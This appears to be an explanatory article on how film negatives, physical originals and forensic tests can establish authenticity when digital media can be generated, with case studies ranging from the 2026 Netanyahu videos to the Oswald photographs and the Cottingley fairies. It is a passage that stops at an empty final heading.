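# Physical and Analog Evidence of Authenticity When Digital Media Can Be Generated

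## What a trust anchor is and why digital recordings need one

A trust anchor is something people accept as reliable in itself and use as a basis for trusting other things. A court that doubts a photocopy, for example, asks for the signed original and accepts the copy only if it matches. Photographs long served as trust anchors themselves. According to Starling Lab's *The Post-Photographic Age Is Here. What Does That Mean for Trust?* (2026), people took photographs for over 180 years as mechanical recordings of light from a real place at a real time. Photographs could be faked in a darkroom or with Photoshop, but a convincing fake took skill and time. Software can now produce realistic pictures, speech and video from a written prompt for pennies, so people can no longer trust a digital file on its own. Possible replacement anchors include film negatives, paper originals, notarised documents,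 in-person meetings and cameras that cryptographically sign their pictures.

### The Netanyahu videos of March 2026

In the second week of the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He gave a video press conference on 12 March, but social media users claimed the footage was fake because his hand seemed to have six fingers in one frame, a well-known flaw of older image generators. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that he had five fingers on each hand throughout the video and that the apparent sixth was the bulge of his palm.

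Three days later Netanyahu posted a video of himself buying coffee and holding up both hands. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how the video made matters worse. Viewers said the coffee stayed too still in the cup, and that a ring vanished from his finger in another video. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave answers calling the genuine footage a deepfake, and X's crowd-written Community Notes repeated the claim. The human rights organisation WITNESS sent the coffee video to three independent teams of experts. All three found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and attributed the oddities to ordinary causes such as a phone's portrait mode, but few of the doubters changed their minds.

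Evidence from outside the file was easier to check. Reuters matched the room to older pictures of the café and took the date from photos and videos the café had posted that day (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026, *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*). The room match is the weaker check, since some generators can start from a picture of a real place. The café's posts came from a second party and tied the visit to a day. On 17 March the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, met Netanyahu and told him that the president had asked for someone to make sure he was all right. Huckabee could see Netanyahu in person, while everyone else had only another video.

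Episodes like this add to the liar's dividend, the advantage that the existence of fakes gives to someone who dismisses genuine evidence as fake. Experiments suggest that the advantage is real, but they don't show how large it is outside the laboratory. Schiff and colleagues showed people reports of a politician's scandal followed by different responses, and write in a summary for Brookings that false claims of misinformation raised support for the politician. According to a preprint by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), the effect did not carry over evenly from written reports to video. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming* reports the preprint's own result: politicians who called a genuine recording a deepfake were rated more competent and credible than politicians who apologised.

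### How well people and software detect generated media

People are poor at recognizing video made by current generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of one person speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers identified 52.6% of the generated clips as fake, but also called 24.0% of the real ones fake. When the open-source generator LTX 2.3 worked from a real first frame, they identified only 25.2% of its clips, so they suspected its output about as often as real footage.

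Results are similar for still pictures when the generator is strong. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the sort of photographs that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on pictures from the two strongest generators. They also mistook 51.3% of genuine receipt photographs for synthetic ones.

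*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports higher human accuracy, about 85% on both real and generated portraits, but the generators it used, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, are no longer current. Accuracy also depends on the choice of pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) selected difficult examples from the generator MidJourney, and 165 users averaged 54%. For sound, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

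Detection software varies widely in accuracy. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published video detectors, all trained on an older collection of face manipulations, on new clips. They measured how often each detector scored a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, where guessing gives 50%. The best reached 69.7%, and one fell to 49.8% from 94.3% on an earlier benchmark. Old training data explains much of this poor performance. Retraining the best detector on one newer generator raised its score above 93% for three commercial systems, but retraining it on a different generator lowered its average score. Free audio detectors look no better, with nine of 11 downloadable ones scoring between about 48% and 63% on a balanced test, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which promotes a commercial competitor.

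*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of detection software. It tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately hard images. The best, a commercial service, correctly identified 98.7% of the fakes and 85.7% of the real images, but 24 detectors missed more than half of the fakes. Because 79 of the images were fake, always answering "fake" would have scored 79% accuracy, and a few detectors did answer "fake" almost every time.

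### Four questions about a record

"Is it real?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

- Origin: who or what made the record?
- Integrity: has anyone altered it since a stated moment?
- Time: when did its maker produce it?
- Truth: did the scene happen as shown, or is the statement in the document true?

Most anchors can help answer only some of these questions. In January 2026 the White House shared a picture of a protester's arrest after someone had digitally added tears and darkened the woman's skin. Adam Rose, who recounts the case for Poynter (2026), proposes that cameras and platforms register each photograph's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A hash registered before the edit would have exposed the alteration. It would not have shown whether the original picture represented the arrest fairly, and a generated picture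 can also have a registered hash.

Four more terms recur in this field. Provenance is the documented history of a record from its making to the present. It bears on all four questions but does not settle any of them by itself. Integrity means that a record has not been altered since a given starting point, so a file that is unaltered since Tuesday may still have been false since Monday. The original is the first physical or digital record of an event or act. Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. Courts relied on chains of custody long before computers, and Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching signed provenance information to media files, apply a similar idea to digital media.

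Some material is neither wholly genuine nor forged. Starling Lab turned a 1940s photograph of the forced detention of Japanese Americans into a scene that viewers could walk through. The software filled in buildings and ground that no camera had recorded, and nothing in the scene marked where the photograph ended. Anyone checking such a scene has to establish the origin and integrity of each part separately.

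### How much a passed test proves

A test is worth as much as its power to separate genuine items from forgeries. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(passes the test | genuine) / P(passes the test | forged)

The prior odds are the odds that the item is genuine before the test, given everything else known about it. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If 95% of genuine items and 5% of forgeries pass a test, the ratio for a pass is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If genuine and forged items are equally common, the odds after a pass are 19 to 1, or a 95% chance that the item is genuine. If there is one genuine item for every nine forgeries, they are 19 to 9, or about 68%.

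Published results produce ratios well above and well below 19. Here a "pass" means that the person or program judged the item real.

| Test | Genuine items that pass | Forgeries that pass | Ratio | Confidence from even odds | Confidence from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative test | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 68% |
| Volunteers, all new video generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
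| Volunteers, LTX 2.3 from a real first frame (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1.02 | 50% | 10% |
| Four AI models, strongest image generator (Tan and colleagues) | 100% | 94.1% | 1.06 | 52% | 11% |
| Second-best image detector (Deshmukh and colleagues) | 90.5% | 16.5% | 5.5 | 85% | 38% |
| Best image detector (Deshmukh and colleagues) | 85.7% | 1.3% | 66 | 99% | 88% |

The ratio of 66 is uncertain because it is based on only 21 real pictures and one missed fake. Three more misses would have lowered it to about 17. A forger with access to the same service could also keep submitting pictures until one passes, then publish it. The ratio for that forger would be far lower than any benchmark indicates.

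A file that anyone could have generated has a likelihood ratio near 1 because the only test is whether it looks and sounds right, and almost every genuine recording and competent forgery passes. Watching the file leaves viewers about as confident as they were before, so their conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior odds. Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed about the Netanyahu videos, reasons this way when he demands much stronger proof of fakery for a video on an official government account than for a random clip on TikTok.

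The same arithmetic applies to a failed test, using failure rates instead of pass rates. The vanishing ring was poor evidence of fakery because compression produces such glitches in genuine video too. By contrast, the four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested called none of the 200 real photographs synthetic. On those results, their rare verdict of "synthetic" is useful evidence, but a verdict of "real" is almost no evidence that a photograph is genuine.

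Several tests can provide much stronger evidence than one, but only if their errors are independent. Two such tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, have a combined ratio of 361, which turns odds of one to nine into roughly 98% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that the four models tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model adds little to the first. Human and model errors were largely uncorrelated, so combining a human's judgment with a model's is more useful.

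### When forgery pays

Forgery becomes common when its reward exceeds its cost and risk, both of which have fallen. LTX 2.3 makes a five-second clip in about three minutes on a single data-centre processor, and Starling Lab points out that a thousand fakes are now as easy to make as one. Forgery is now worthwhile even for rewards that would rarely have justified hiring a retoucher. Tan and colleagues cite reports of online shoppers who sent in AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to claim refunds, while the platforms said they could not tell whether the pictures were AI-generated.

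Easily generated fakes therefore weaken a recording as evidence in two ways. Better fakes push the likelihood ratio towards 1, and more of them lower the prior odds that the recording is real. How far those odds have fallen is uncertain and depends on where an item comes from. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checkers at Full Fact examine, according to their *What's the harm?* (2026), but fact-checkers look at material that is already under suspicion. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimated that half of widely viewed internet content is fake in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, broadcast in October 2026. If this one expert's estimate is right, a widely viewed clip starts at even odds, and a "real" verdict from someone as skilled as Shykula's volunteers raises confidence that it is real only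 to about 62%.

Physical objects and face-to-face checks can restore some of the effort and risk that forgery used to involve. A forger has to make each object separately, get it past someone who can handle it, and perhaps appear in person. These protections are lost once the evidence is digital, because a generator can produce a picture of a negative, a scan of a stamped deed or a video of a handshake. The staff who decide refund claims rarely see the damaged goods, so they have to judge the rotten fruit from an image. An object anchors trust directly only for the person who examines it. Everyone else depends on that person's word and on the channel that carries it, as the public did when Huckabee came to see whether Netanyahu was alive.

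## How a film negative records a scene and how examiners test it

Film records a scene chemically on a strip of plastic that sat inside the camera when the shutter opened. Examiners can put that strip under a microscope, compare it with other film and sometimes identify the camera that exposed it.

### From light to negative

Black-and-white film is coated with an emulsion, a thin layer of gelatin containing crystals of silver halide, a salt of silver with bromine, chlorine or iodine. In average films the crystals are about 0.6 to 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre across. Light striking a crystal knocks an electron loose. The electron settles at a flaw in the crystal and attracts a silver ion, and the two combine into an atom of silver metal. Once a few atoms have gathered in one spot, a developer can act on the crystal. The crystals that received enough light form an invisible pattern called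 the latent image.

The developer, a chemical bath, turns those crystals into black metallic silver and leaves the others almost untouched. A second bath, the fixer, dissolves the remaining silver halide so that light can no longer change the film. The result is a negative, in which bright parts of the scene are dark and dark parts are clear. To make a print, a technician shines light through the negative onto paper with a similar coating, which reverses the tones again.

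Colour film repeats the process in at least three layers, each sensitive to a different colour. According to *Scanning of colour and bw film and photographs for image processing*, by-products of development form coloured dyes alongside the silver. A bleach then turns the silver back into a salt, which the fixer removes, leaving only the dyes.

Under magnification, an even grey sky appears as an irregular scatter of silver clumps, called grain. The grain's appearance varies with the type of film, the exposure and the development, so pasting a head from one photograph onto a body from another can leave two different grain patterns in one picture.

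### What else the film records

A strip of film picks up several kinds of evidence besides the picture:

- Frame edges: the film lies behind an opening in the camera, and the outline of that opening becomes the border of the image. Nicks, moulding flaws and dust along the opening show up as small irregularities in the border.
- Scratches: rough spots inside the camera scrape the film as it winds from one side to the other, often in the same place on every frame.
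- Edge printing: many manufacturers expose lettering and numbers along the margin before they sell the film, and these appear during development. Pritchard (2011) uses edge numbers and the shape of the perforations to tell types of 35 mm cinema film apart.
- Neighbouring frames: an uncut strip shows what the camera photographed just before and just after.

Careless processing leaves water spots and small tears in the emulsion. The public never sees most of this evidence, because commercial prints usually have white borders that hide the frame edge, and a scan posted online may show only the picture.

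### The case for film as an anchor

In the film era, people commonly regarded the negative as the source of truth and the print as something a darkroom worker could manipulate. Generated images have revived that view. In Fstoppers' *The Pursuit of Truth*, photographer Kim Simpson proposes film as a backup for photojournalism, whose negatives would serve as "physical evidence of the captured moment" when someone questions a picture.

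A generated picture has no negative, so a forger who needs one must make it with film and chemicals. Altering a finished negative means changing silver or dye at a very small scale, and one of Simpson's readers thought this practically impossible on colour film without leaving traces on the surface. Another reader asked whether someone could photograph an edited print on film. This is possible, and there are other ways to transfer a digital image to film, so a single frame with no known history is weak evidence of authenticity.

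An uncut roll is better evidence than a single negative. Suppose a disputed picture is frame 17 of 36. Its edge marks should match those of frames 16 and 18, scratches should continue across the gaps, and the maker's numbers should run in order. The other frames should also fit the photographer's account, for example by showing the same street a minute earlier, with the same weather and the same people in the same clothes. Anyone who can identify a person or place in frame 16 helps establish when and where frame 17 was taken. Each extra frame gives a forger another chance to make a mistake. This protection is weaker if the forger exposed the whole roll, or if the photographer cut it up and threw most of it away.

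Scans lack these safeguards. One of Simpson's readers suggested that processing labs, which already develop and scan customers' film, could also host the scans and certify them as unmodified.

### Matching film to a camera and a roll

Forensic examiners have long used these marks in criminal cases. *Forensic Examination of Photographic Equipment and Materials* (Creer, 1984) describes methods for examining cameras, negatives and prints. Investigators have recently compared negatives in the dispute over who took "The Terror of War", the 1972 photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam.

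An Australian appeal shows how much such a comparison can establish. In July 1982, police photographed a fingermark on the back of a stolen bank cheque, and the negatives helped convict a man in Perth the following year. He later claimed that police had replaced the original negatives with poor second- or third-generation copies to hide fine detail that would have exposed the mark as a forgery. *Identification of 35mm Photographic Negatives Using Frame Edge Defects* (Lennard and Stoilovic, 2002) describes how the Australian Federal Police laboratory tested his claim.

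The camera, an Olympus OM-2, was missing, but the laboratory had a large collection of negatives that the camera had exposed in Canberra between 1981 and 1983. Examiners viewed these and the disputed strips under a comparison microscope, which shows two objects side by side, at magnifications up to about 30×. Most of the edge marks came from dust and other particles inside the camera. The pattern of marks changed over time, so film with all the marks seen in July 1982 could only have been exposed in that camera between December 1981 and October 1982. The examiners concluded that the disputed strips were originals.

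The finding answered the claim about substituted negatives, but it left open whether the fingermark was genuine, because an original negative shows only that the mark was on the cheque when police photographed it. The circumstances match the Perth Mint swindle, in which thieves used stolen cheques to obtain 49 gold bars. Brady writes in the newspaper *Green Left* that an appeal in that case rested substantially on the possibility of a forged fingerprint. A defence expert alleged that police had bleached the cheque before planting the print, which only an examination of the paper could test. Courts overturned the convictions of all three defendants in 2004, but that does not establish that the print was forged.

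Dust explains most of the marks in the Olympus case, but that case may not be typical. Kuppuswamy (2004), in *Studies on the formation, temporal evolution & forensic applications of camera fingerprints*, exposed film in brand-new cameras of several makes at regular intervals over two years. He compared the negatives with the cameras' film openings at magnifications of 10× to 40×. The marks came mostly from manufacturing flaws and only occasionally from dirt or fibres, and they stayed stable enough to identify a camera. Even cameras made at about the same time had different marks.

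The two findings are compatible if dust builds up with use, since a police camera in regular service collects more than a new one. Permanent flaws can identify a camera years later but are little help in dating a frame. Dust can narrow the date, as it did in Perth, but cleaning the camera may remove the evidence. Kuppuswamy also found that the lens aperture and the distance to the subject strongly affected how the marks appeared, so a poor match may mean only that the photographer used a different aperture or distance.

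Examiners can sometimes reconstruct rolls of film that have been cut up. New South Wales police investigating the disappearance of a young girl had 157 colour transparencies (positive images on film) and a suspect camera. Westwood and Novotny (2005), in *Examination of 35 mm Color Transparencies*, traced the pictures to 26 rolls and at least two cameras, including the suspect camera. Their method works equally well on negatives. Sorting pictures into rolls restores part of the protection that an uncut strip gives, because a date or place established for one frame helps to date or locate the others.

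### The Oswald backyard photographs

A US congressional inquiry applied nearly all of these tests to three snapshots of Lee Harvey Oswald, whom police arrested for the murder of President John F. Kennedy in 1963. The pictures show him in his backyard with a rifle, a pistol and two left-wing newspapers. When police showed him an enlargement, Oswald said someone had put his head on another person's body. His widow, Marina, testified that she had taken the photographs. The Warren Commission, the first official inquiry into the murder, accepted them as genuine, but critics continued to call them composites. In the late 1970s a panel of photographic experts examined them again for the House Select Committee on Assassinations, which published the findings in *The Oswald Backyard Photographs* (1979).

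The panel worked only with original negatives and first-generation prints, because copies lose detail in bright and dark areas and can introduce new defects. It recognised first-generation prints by scratches and emulsion tears too fine to survive another round of copying. The original materials showed a soft shadow across Oswald's chin. Copying had hardened this shadow into what looked like a sharp line in published copies, and a popular objection held that a forger might have joined two pictures there.

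Two outside experts had called the pictures fake after examining copies. One, an analyst at the Canadian defence department, told the committee that he had spent less than an hour on "very poor copies". The other, the British forensic photographer Malcolm Thompson, deferred to the panel after studying a summary of its work, but he still found the chin suspicious and doubted that a computer could detect a rephotographed composite.

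Better prints also helped to identify the rifle. In 1964 an FBI examiner saw a notch in the stock but too few distinctive marks to be certain. *Testimony of Calvin S. McCamy and Sgt. Cecil W. Kirk* records the 1978 hearing in which Kirk, a police photographer on the panel, said he had matched a chip in the wood using a sharper print that the FBI never had. He concluded that it was the same rifle.

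**Camera marks.** Oswald's camera was an Imperial Reflex, a cheap plastic model. Test film from it showed the same edge marks and scratches every time. The panel found 11 of the edge marks on the one surviving negative, which shows pose 133-B, and on an uncropped print of a second pose, 133-A. In a separate study for the panel, specialists at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) compared 20-centimetre prints from the Oswald negative and from their own test film. Both had prominent scratches 36, 45, 52 and 112 millimetres from the left edge. Family snapshots from the Oswalds' belongings had the same camera marks, so the same camera had taken them.

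Only two other Imperial Reflex cameras were used for comparison. Both left different marks, but two cameras are too few to estimate how often a false match would occur. The detail of the match is more persuasive. If another camera left four scratches at random positions across the print, the chance of all four falling within a millimetre of these would be roughly one in four million. This is only a rough guide, because real scratches are not perfectly random.

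**Grain and density.** A scanner measured the light passing through tiny squares of the 133-B negative, each smaller than a silver grain, and gave each square one of 1,024 density values. A computer then searched the data for edges and changes in grain. The grain was the same above and below the chin. One enhancement method brought out very fine, broken lines near the chin, but it also brought out similar, fainter lines in a negative known to be authentic.

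A different line appeared on prints of 133-A, running from the ear to the chin and curving back into a closed ring. A photographed join would consist of silver grains and look broken up at that scale, but this line was continuous and thinner than the grains. The panel identified it as the edge of a dried water drop. The drop must have dried on the negative, because the mark appeared on more than one print.

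**Stereo viewing.** The camera had moved slightly between exposures, so 133-A and 133-B showed the yard from two viewpoints, as a pair of eyes would. To confirm the movement, the panel measured the distances from a foreground post to the fence pickets on either side and divided one by the other, which cancelled out differences in print size. At the lowest of the three heights measured, the ratio was 1.32 for 133-A and 1.58 for 133-B. The edges were too blurred for precise measurement, but the ratio was higher for 133-B at all three heights.

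In a stereo viewer, the post stood out in front of the fence, and many of the leaves on a bush turned out to be shadows on the wall behind it. A background copied from a single photograph would have looked flat. A retoucher who altered one picture would also have had to match the change almost perfectly in the other, or the altered part would have seemed to be in front of the scene or behind it.

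**Shadows.** The sun is so far away that lines from objects to their shadows are effectively parallel. In a photograph, perspective usually makes these lines converge on a single point, as railway tracks seem to do in the distance. The panel drew lines from the stairway, the rifle muzzle, the pistol butt and Oswald's nose to their shadows, and all the lines met at one point. Three shadows, probably from overhead cables, moved up the post from one picture to the next, which showed that the poses were taken in the order 133-C, 133-B, 133-A. The photographer's framing improved in the same order.

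The best evidence of when the pictures were taken came from the newspapers. They were dated 11 and 24 March 1963, but the publishers had posted them on 7 and 21 March, so a printed date is not always the earliest possible date. The FBI established that the newspapers had not reached Oswald until 27 or 28 March, and the committee determined that he had signed the back of a 133-A print by 5 April. A forger would therefore have had about ten days to get access to the yard, camera, rifle and newspapers. The newspapers set only the earliest date, and the latest depends on the signature being genuine and correctly dated.

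### Could a forgery have escaped the panel?

The panel reported that it "detects no evidence of fakery". McCamy, one of its photographic scientists, told the committee that this result "doesn't prove that it was not faked". He and his colleagues believed that someone could make a fake they could not detect.

Another panel member, Frank Scott, spent 40 hours with an assistant trying to make a convincing fake. They placed a six-foot photograph of a six-foot man in a real backyard and photographed the scene. McCamy recognised the result as a fake while pulling it out of the envelope, because the shadows on the man's dark suit did not match those on the railing behind him. This single attempt, using one method, shows that a convincing fake was difficult to make, but it is weak evidence of what the best forger could have achieved.

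The RIT specialists made a more convincing copy by photographing an existing print with Oswald's own camera, using an extra lens to focus at short range. The new negative had the expected edge marks, scratches, uneven sharpness and consistent grain. They concluded that a copy could pass as an original, but listed several clues that might expose it. The extra lens made straight lines bend more strongly, and copying tended to lose detail in bright and dark areas. Photographing a flat picture also doesn't produce the wide-angle effect, which stretches solid objects towards the edge of a frame. Oswald's head changed shape between poses as expected from this effect, so a forger would have had to build those changes into the artwork beforehand.

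The copying experiment limits what the camera match can prove. Let *q* be the share of possible forgeries made with Oswald's camera, and *e* the chance that a different camera would leave the same marks. If a genuine picture always matches, the likelihood ratio for a match is:

1 / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *e*]

When *e* is tiny, the ratio is close to 1/*q*. If one forgery in ten would have used Oswald's camera, a match gives a ratio of about 10, however intricate the marks are. Anyone trying to frame Oswald had good reason to use his camera, so *q* could be much higher and the ratio much lower. The match is strong evidence that the negative was exposed in his camera, but much weaker evidence that the scene was real.

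The stereo pair and the shadows are more useful against such a forger because access to the camera does not make either easier to fake. McCamy guessed that two pictures gave the panel something like 50 or 100 times the advantage of one. His reasoning is sound, because the second picture let the panel check the depth of every object in the first. The committee also thought it unlikely that a skilled forger would risk detection three times when one picture would have been enough.

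### Objections and later tests

The most serious gap is the missing negative. Dallas police reported finding two negatives, but only one reached the Warren Commission, and no official record explains why. The density scan required an original negative, so it covered only one of the three poses. With the negatives of the other two poses, the panel could also have checked whether all three came from the same roll.

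Griffith (1995), in *The HSCA and Fraud in the Backyard Rifle Photos*, also argues that a forger could have duplicated the edge marks and scratches, and the RIT copy supports him on that point. He doubts that a hand-held camera would have moved so little between exposures. He suggests that the small differences in the background could have come from keystoning, a distortion produced by tilting a picture during copying or printing.

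Keystoning can change ratios like those the panel measured, so the measurements alone do not rule it out. The stereo test is better evidence against it because, as McCamy explained, a print photographed from two angles still looks flat in a stereo viewer, whereas the backyard had depth.

Griffith also reports graphics specialist Jack White's claim that neither the 133-B negative nor the uncropped 133-A print shows the edge printing found on roll film. If so, he argues, the forger used sheet film, which the Imperial Reflex could not take. The panel did not address edge printing in its report. The scratches suggest roll film, since winding it through the camera would produce them, but Griffith believes a forger could have made them by drawing other film across the same surfaces. Independently examining the negative's full margin would be the best way to check White's claim.

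Hany Farid later used computer models to test claims that the Oswald backyard photographs had been tampered with. One claim was that the shadows on Oswald's face and on the ground pointed to different times of day (Farid, 2010, *A 3-D Photo Forensic Analysis of the Lee Harvey Oswald Backyard Photo*). Farid modelled Oswald's head and parts of the yard and found that the sun alone could account for all the shadows (Live Science, *Incriminating Photo of Lee Harvey Oswald Not Faked*).

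Critics had also said that Oswald seemed to be standing off balance. Pittala, Whiting and Farid (2015), in *A 3-D Stability Analysis of Lee Harvey Oswald in the Backyard Photo*, built a jointed model of a man of his height, 1.75 metres, and posed it to match one of the photographs. They gave each of 14 body segments a realistic mass, added the pistol and rifle, and calculated the overall centre of mass:

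**c** = (Σ *m*ᵢ**c**ᵢ + *m*ₚ**c**ₚ + *m*ᵣ**c**ᵣ) / (Σ *m*ᵢ + *m*ₚ + *m*ᵣ)

Here *m* is a mass and **c** the position of its centre, with *i* standing for the body segments, *p* for the pistol and *r* for the rifle. A standing figure is stable if its overall centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by the points where its feet touch the ground, and the model met this condition. In each of a million trials, the researchers then moved each of the 16 masses by up to 10 centimetres in a random direction. Only 0.01% of the trials produced an unstable pose.

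The 10-centimetre figure makes the trials sound more severe than they were. Independent random movements largely cancel out, so the overall centre of mass typically shifts sideways by only about two centimetres. If the researchers had misjudged the lean of the whole body, the errors would have added up instead. They also acknowledge that many three-dimensional arrangements fit a single photograph. Their model therefore shows that Oswald could have stood in that position, contrary to the claim that the pose was impossible, but it cannot show that he did.

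Farid told Live Science that such a perfect forgery was highly improbable with the technology of 1963. That argument is much weaker for a negative developed today, because a forger can use software to calculate consistent shadows and perspective, then photograph the result on film.

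## How a film negative can carry a false picture

A negative can be free of retouching and still show something that never happened. Someone may have staged the scene. A darkroom worker may have combined several photographs and made a new negative of the result. Or a forger may have exposed an edited or generated digital picture onto fresh film. In each case the film responds to light normally, so an examination of the film alone may find nothing wrong.

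### A staged scene: the Cottingley fairies

In July 1917 Elsie Wright, a teenager in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley, borrowed her father's camera and photographed her cousin, Frances Griffiths, behind a group of small dancing fairies. Two months later Frances photographed Elsie with a gnome. The negatives were glass plates, which carry the same kind of emulsion as film. Edward Gardner, a lecturer on the occult, obtained them in 1920 and lent them to Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes. *The Coming of the Fairies* (Doyle, 1922) presented the pictures as strong evidence that fairies exist.

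Gardner had the plates examined by Harold Snelling, a photographer with over thirty years in the trade. Snelling was certain that each plate had received only one exposure and that the fairies had moved while the shutter was open. He also wrote in his published statement that there was "no trace whatever of studio work involving card or paper models". Two experts at Kodak also found no sign of a trick, but they would not vouch for the pictures because they thought they could produce similar ones themselves. The photographic manufacturer Illingworth declined for much the same reason.

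Elsie drew the fairies on paper, cut them out and mounted them on pins, as Ferguson explains in *Power at play in paranormal history* (2024). Snelling was right that nobody had exposed the plates twice, but that finding has a likelihood ratio of 1 for distinguishing paper fairies from living ones, because either could be photographed in a single exposure. Kodak's experts found no more wrong with the plates than Snelling did, but they drew a more careful conclusion.

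The pictures did contain clues. One of Doyle's correspondents, May Bowley, remarked on the figures' lack of shadow and "somewhat artificial-looking flatness". Photographers objected that the shadows on the fairies differed from those on the girl, and Doyle replied that fairies were made of a faintly luminous substance. Another critic noticed that the dancers were sharp, although the waterfall behind them had blurred enough to suggest an exposure of a second or more. He suspected that the picture had been taken in a studio with an expensive lens. A simpler explanation would be that the figures were almost still.

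Doyle eventually decided that the case depended more on the children's character and circumstances than on the plates. That was sensible, but he assumed that two girls "of the artisan class" could not perform photographic tricks. According to Ferguson, Elsie had worked for a local photography studio and a Christmas card factory, and had a history of drawing fairies.

Gardner then gave the cousins new cameras and secretly marked plates so that any tampering would be exposed, according to the National Science and Media Museum's *The story of the Cottingley Fairies*. They produced three more fairy pictures in 1920. The marks could show that the girls had returned the same plates, but not what had been in front of the camera. Two of the new pictures again used cut-outs, and the third was a double exposure. Google Arts & Culture's *The Cottingley Fairies* says Snelling declared these genuine too,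 but the words it quotes also appear in his statement on the first two pictures. If he did pass all three, he missed a double exposure, which he had told Gardner any experienced person could detect at once.

The public saw pictures made from new negatives Snelling had made with stronger contrast, not from the original plates. The photography historian Geoffrey Crawley later showed that Snelling had considerably retouched the first picture before a magazine printed it. Snelling eventually received a third of the price of the prints sold to the public.

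The cousins revealed the method in the early 1980s, more than sixty years after the first picture. Elsie described it in a letter to Crawley in 1983. Frances agreed that the first four pictures were fakes but maintained that she had seen real fairies on other occasions. Ferguson objects to calling the affair a deliberate hoax, because the girls had meant the first pictures as a family joke and then felt unable to confess.

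### Several photographs in one

Photographers could sometimes combine pictures in the camera instead of the darkroom. In 1905 the firm that made Elsie's father's camera advertised another model with a device for exposing each half of a plate separately. The firm suggested using it to show a person pushing himself in a wheelbarrow.

A technician can make finer joins in the darkroom by masking parts of the paper and printing a different negative onto each area. The technician then photographs the finished print to make a new negative. This negative is a single piece of film with no cuts or paint, so an examiner has to look for mismatched grain, hard edges and inconsistent shadows, as the panel did with the Oswald photographs.

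Computers removed much of this labour, because a forger can now assemble the picture on a screen and then put it on film. In *Digital Imaging Technology Issues for the Courts* (version 2.1, 15 January 2011), SWGIT, a US working group on forensic imaging, said that manipulated negatives made this way "can be indistinguishable from the results of traditional film photography". It also said that "in most cases, manipulation is detectable by those trained to do so". SWGIT gave no error rate for these examiners, and it wrote a decade before convincing image generators became widely available.

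### Ways of putting a digital picture on film

A film recorder exposes a digital file onto film, point by point. Film-makers and archives have long used these machines to turn digital footage into cinema prints. Colorlab (2010), for example, listed transfer to 16 mm and 35 mm film among its ordinary services. Recorders also make slides and large negatives for printing.

Prepress Express' 2026 price list, *Durst LVT Rhino Film Recorder Output*, lists 4-by-5-inch negatives at $85 to $95 and 8-by-10-inch negatives at $130 to $140. Delivery normally takes two to four days. The company's film recorder accepts only 8-by-10-inch sheets, which staff cut to make the smaller sizes (Prepress Express, *LVT 4x5 E-6 pricing update*, 2026), so none of its negatives come from a roll.

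Negatives in the 35 mm format have become harder to buy. In *Gammatech out of business*, a February 2026 discussion on the photography forum Photrio, Sebastian_F wrote that a now-closed supplier had charged about $6 each, and that the cheapest replacement anyone had suggested cost $30. Another member pointed out that six 35 mm pictures fit on one 4-by-5-inch negative. At the prices above, that comes to about $15 a picture, but the pieces would lack the perforations and edge numbers of real 35 mm film.

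Rephotographing a generated image on film needs no special machine. In *Authenticity and how it relates to film and AI images*, Goodman-Wilson describes generating a series of pictures of a Lisbon street festival, displaying them on a 4K television and photographing the screen with a 1959 Canon camera. He filled about half a roll of Ilford black-and-white film. The negatives have consecutive frame numbers and seem to show one occasion, so they imitate part of the evidence of authenticity that an uncut roll normally gives. Anyone who already owns a camera and a television needs to pay only for the film and its development. A print can be photographed instead of a screen, and one Photrio member makes negatives by projecting an image from a liquid-crystal display through a darkroom enlarger.

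Instant film is easier still. An ordinary instant photograph develops into a finished print and usually leaves no negative, so people may take the print for a unique original. Printers now put phone pictures on the same kind of film:

- Fujifilm (2026) announced the instax mini Link+, which prints from a smartphone onto card-sized instant film. DIYPhotography's *Fujifilm Launches Instax mini Link+ Printer for Creative Smartphone Prints* gives the US price as $169.95.
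- The Polaroid Lab projects a phone's screen through three lenses onto standard Polaroid film. The Pop Insider reported a launch price of $129.99. Polaroid advertises it as a way to "turn your pixels into proof".

### Traces of the transfer

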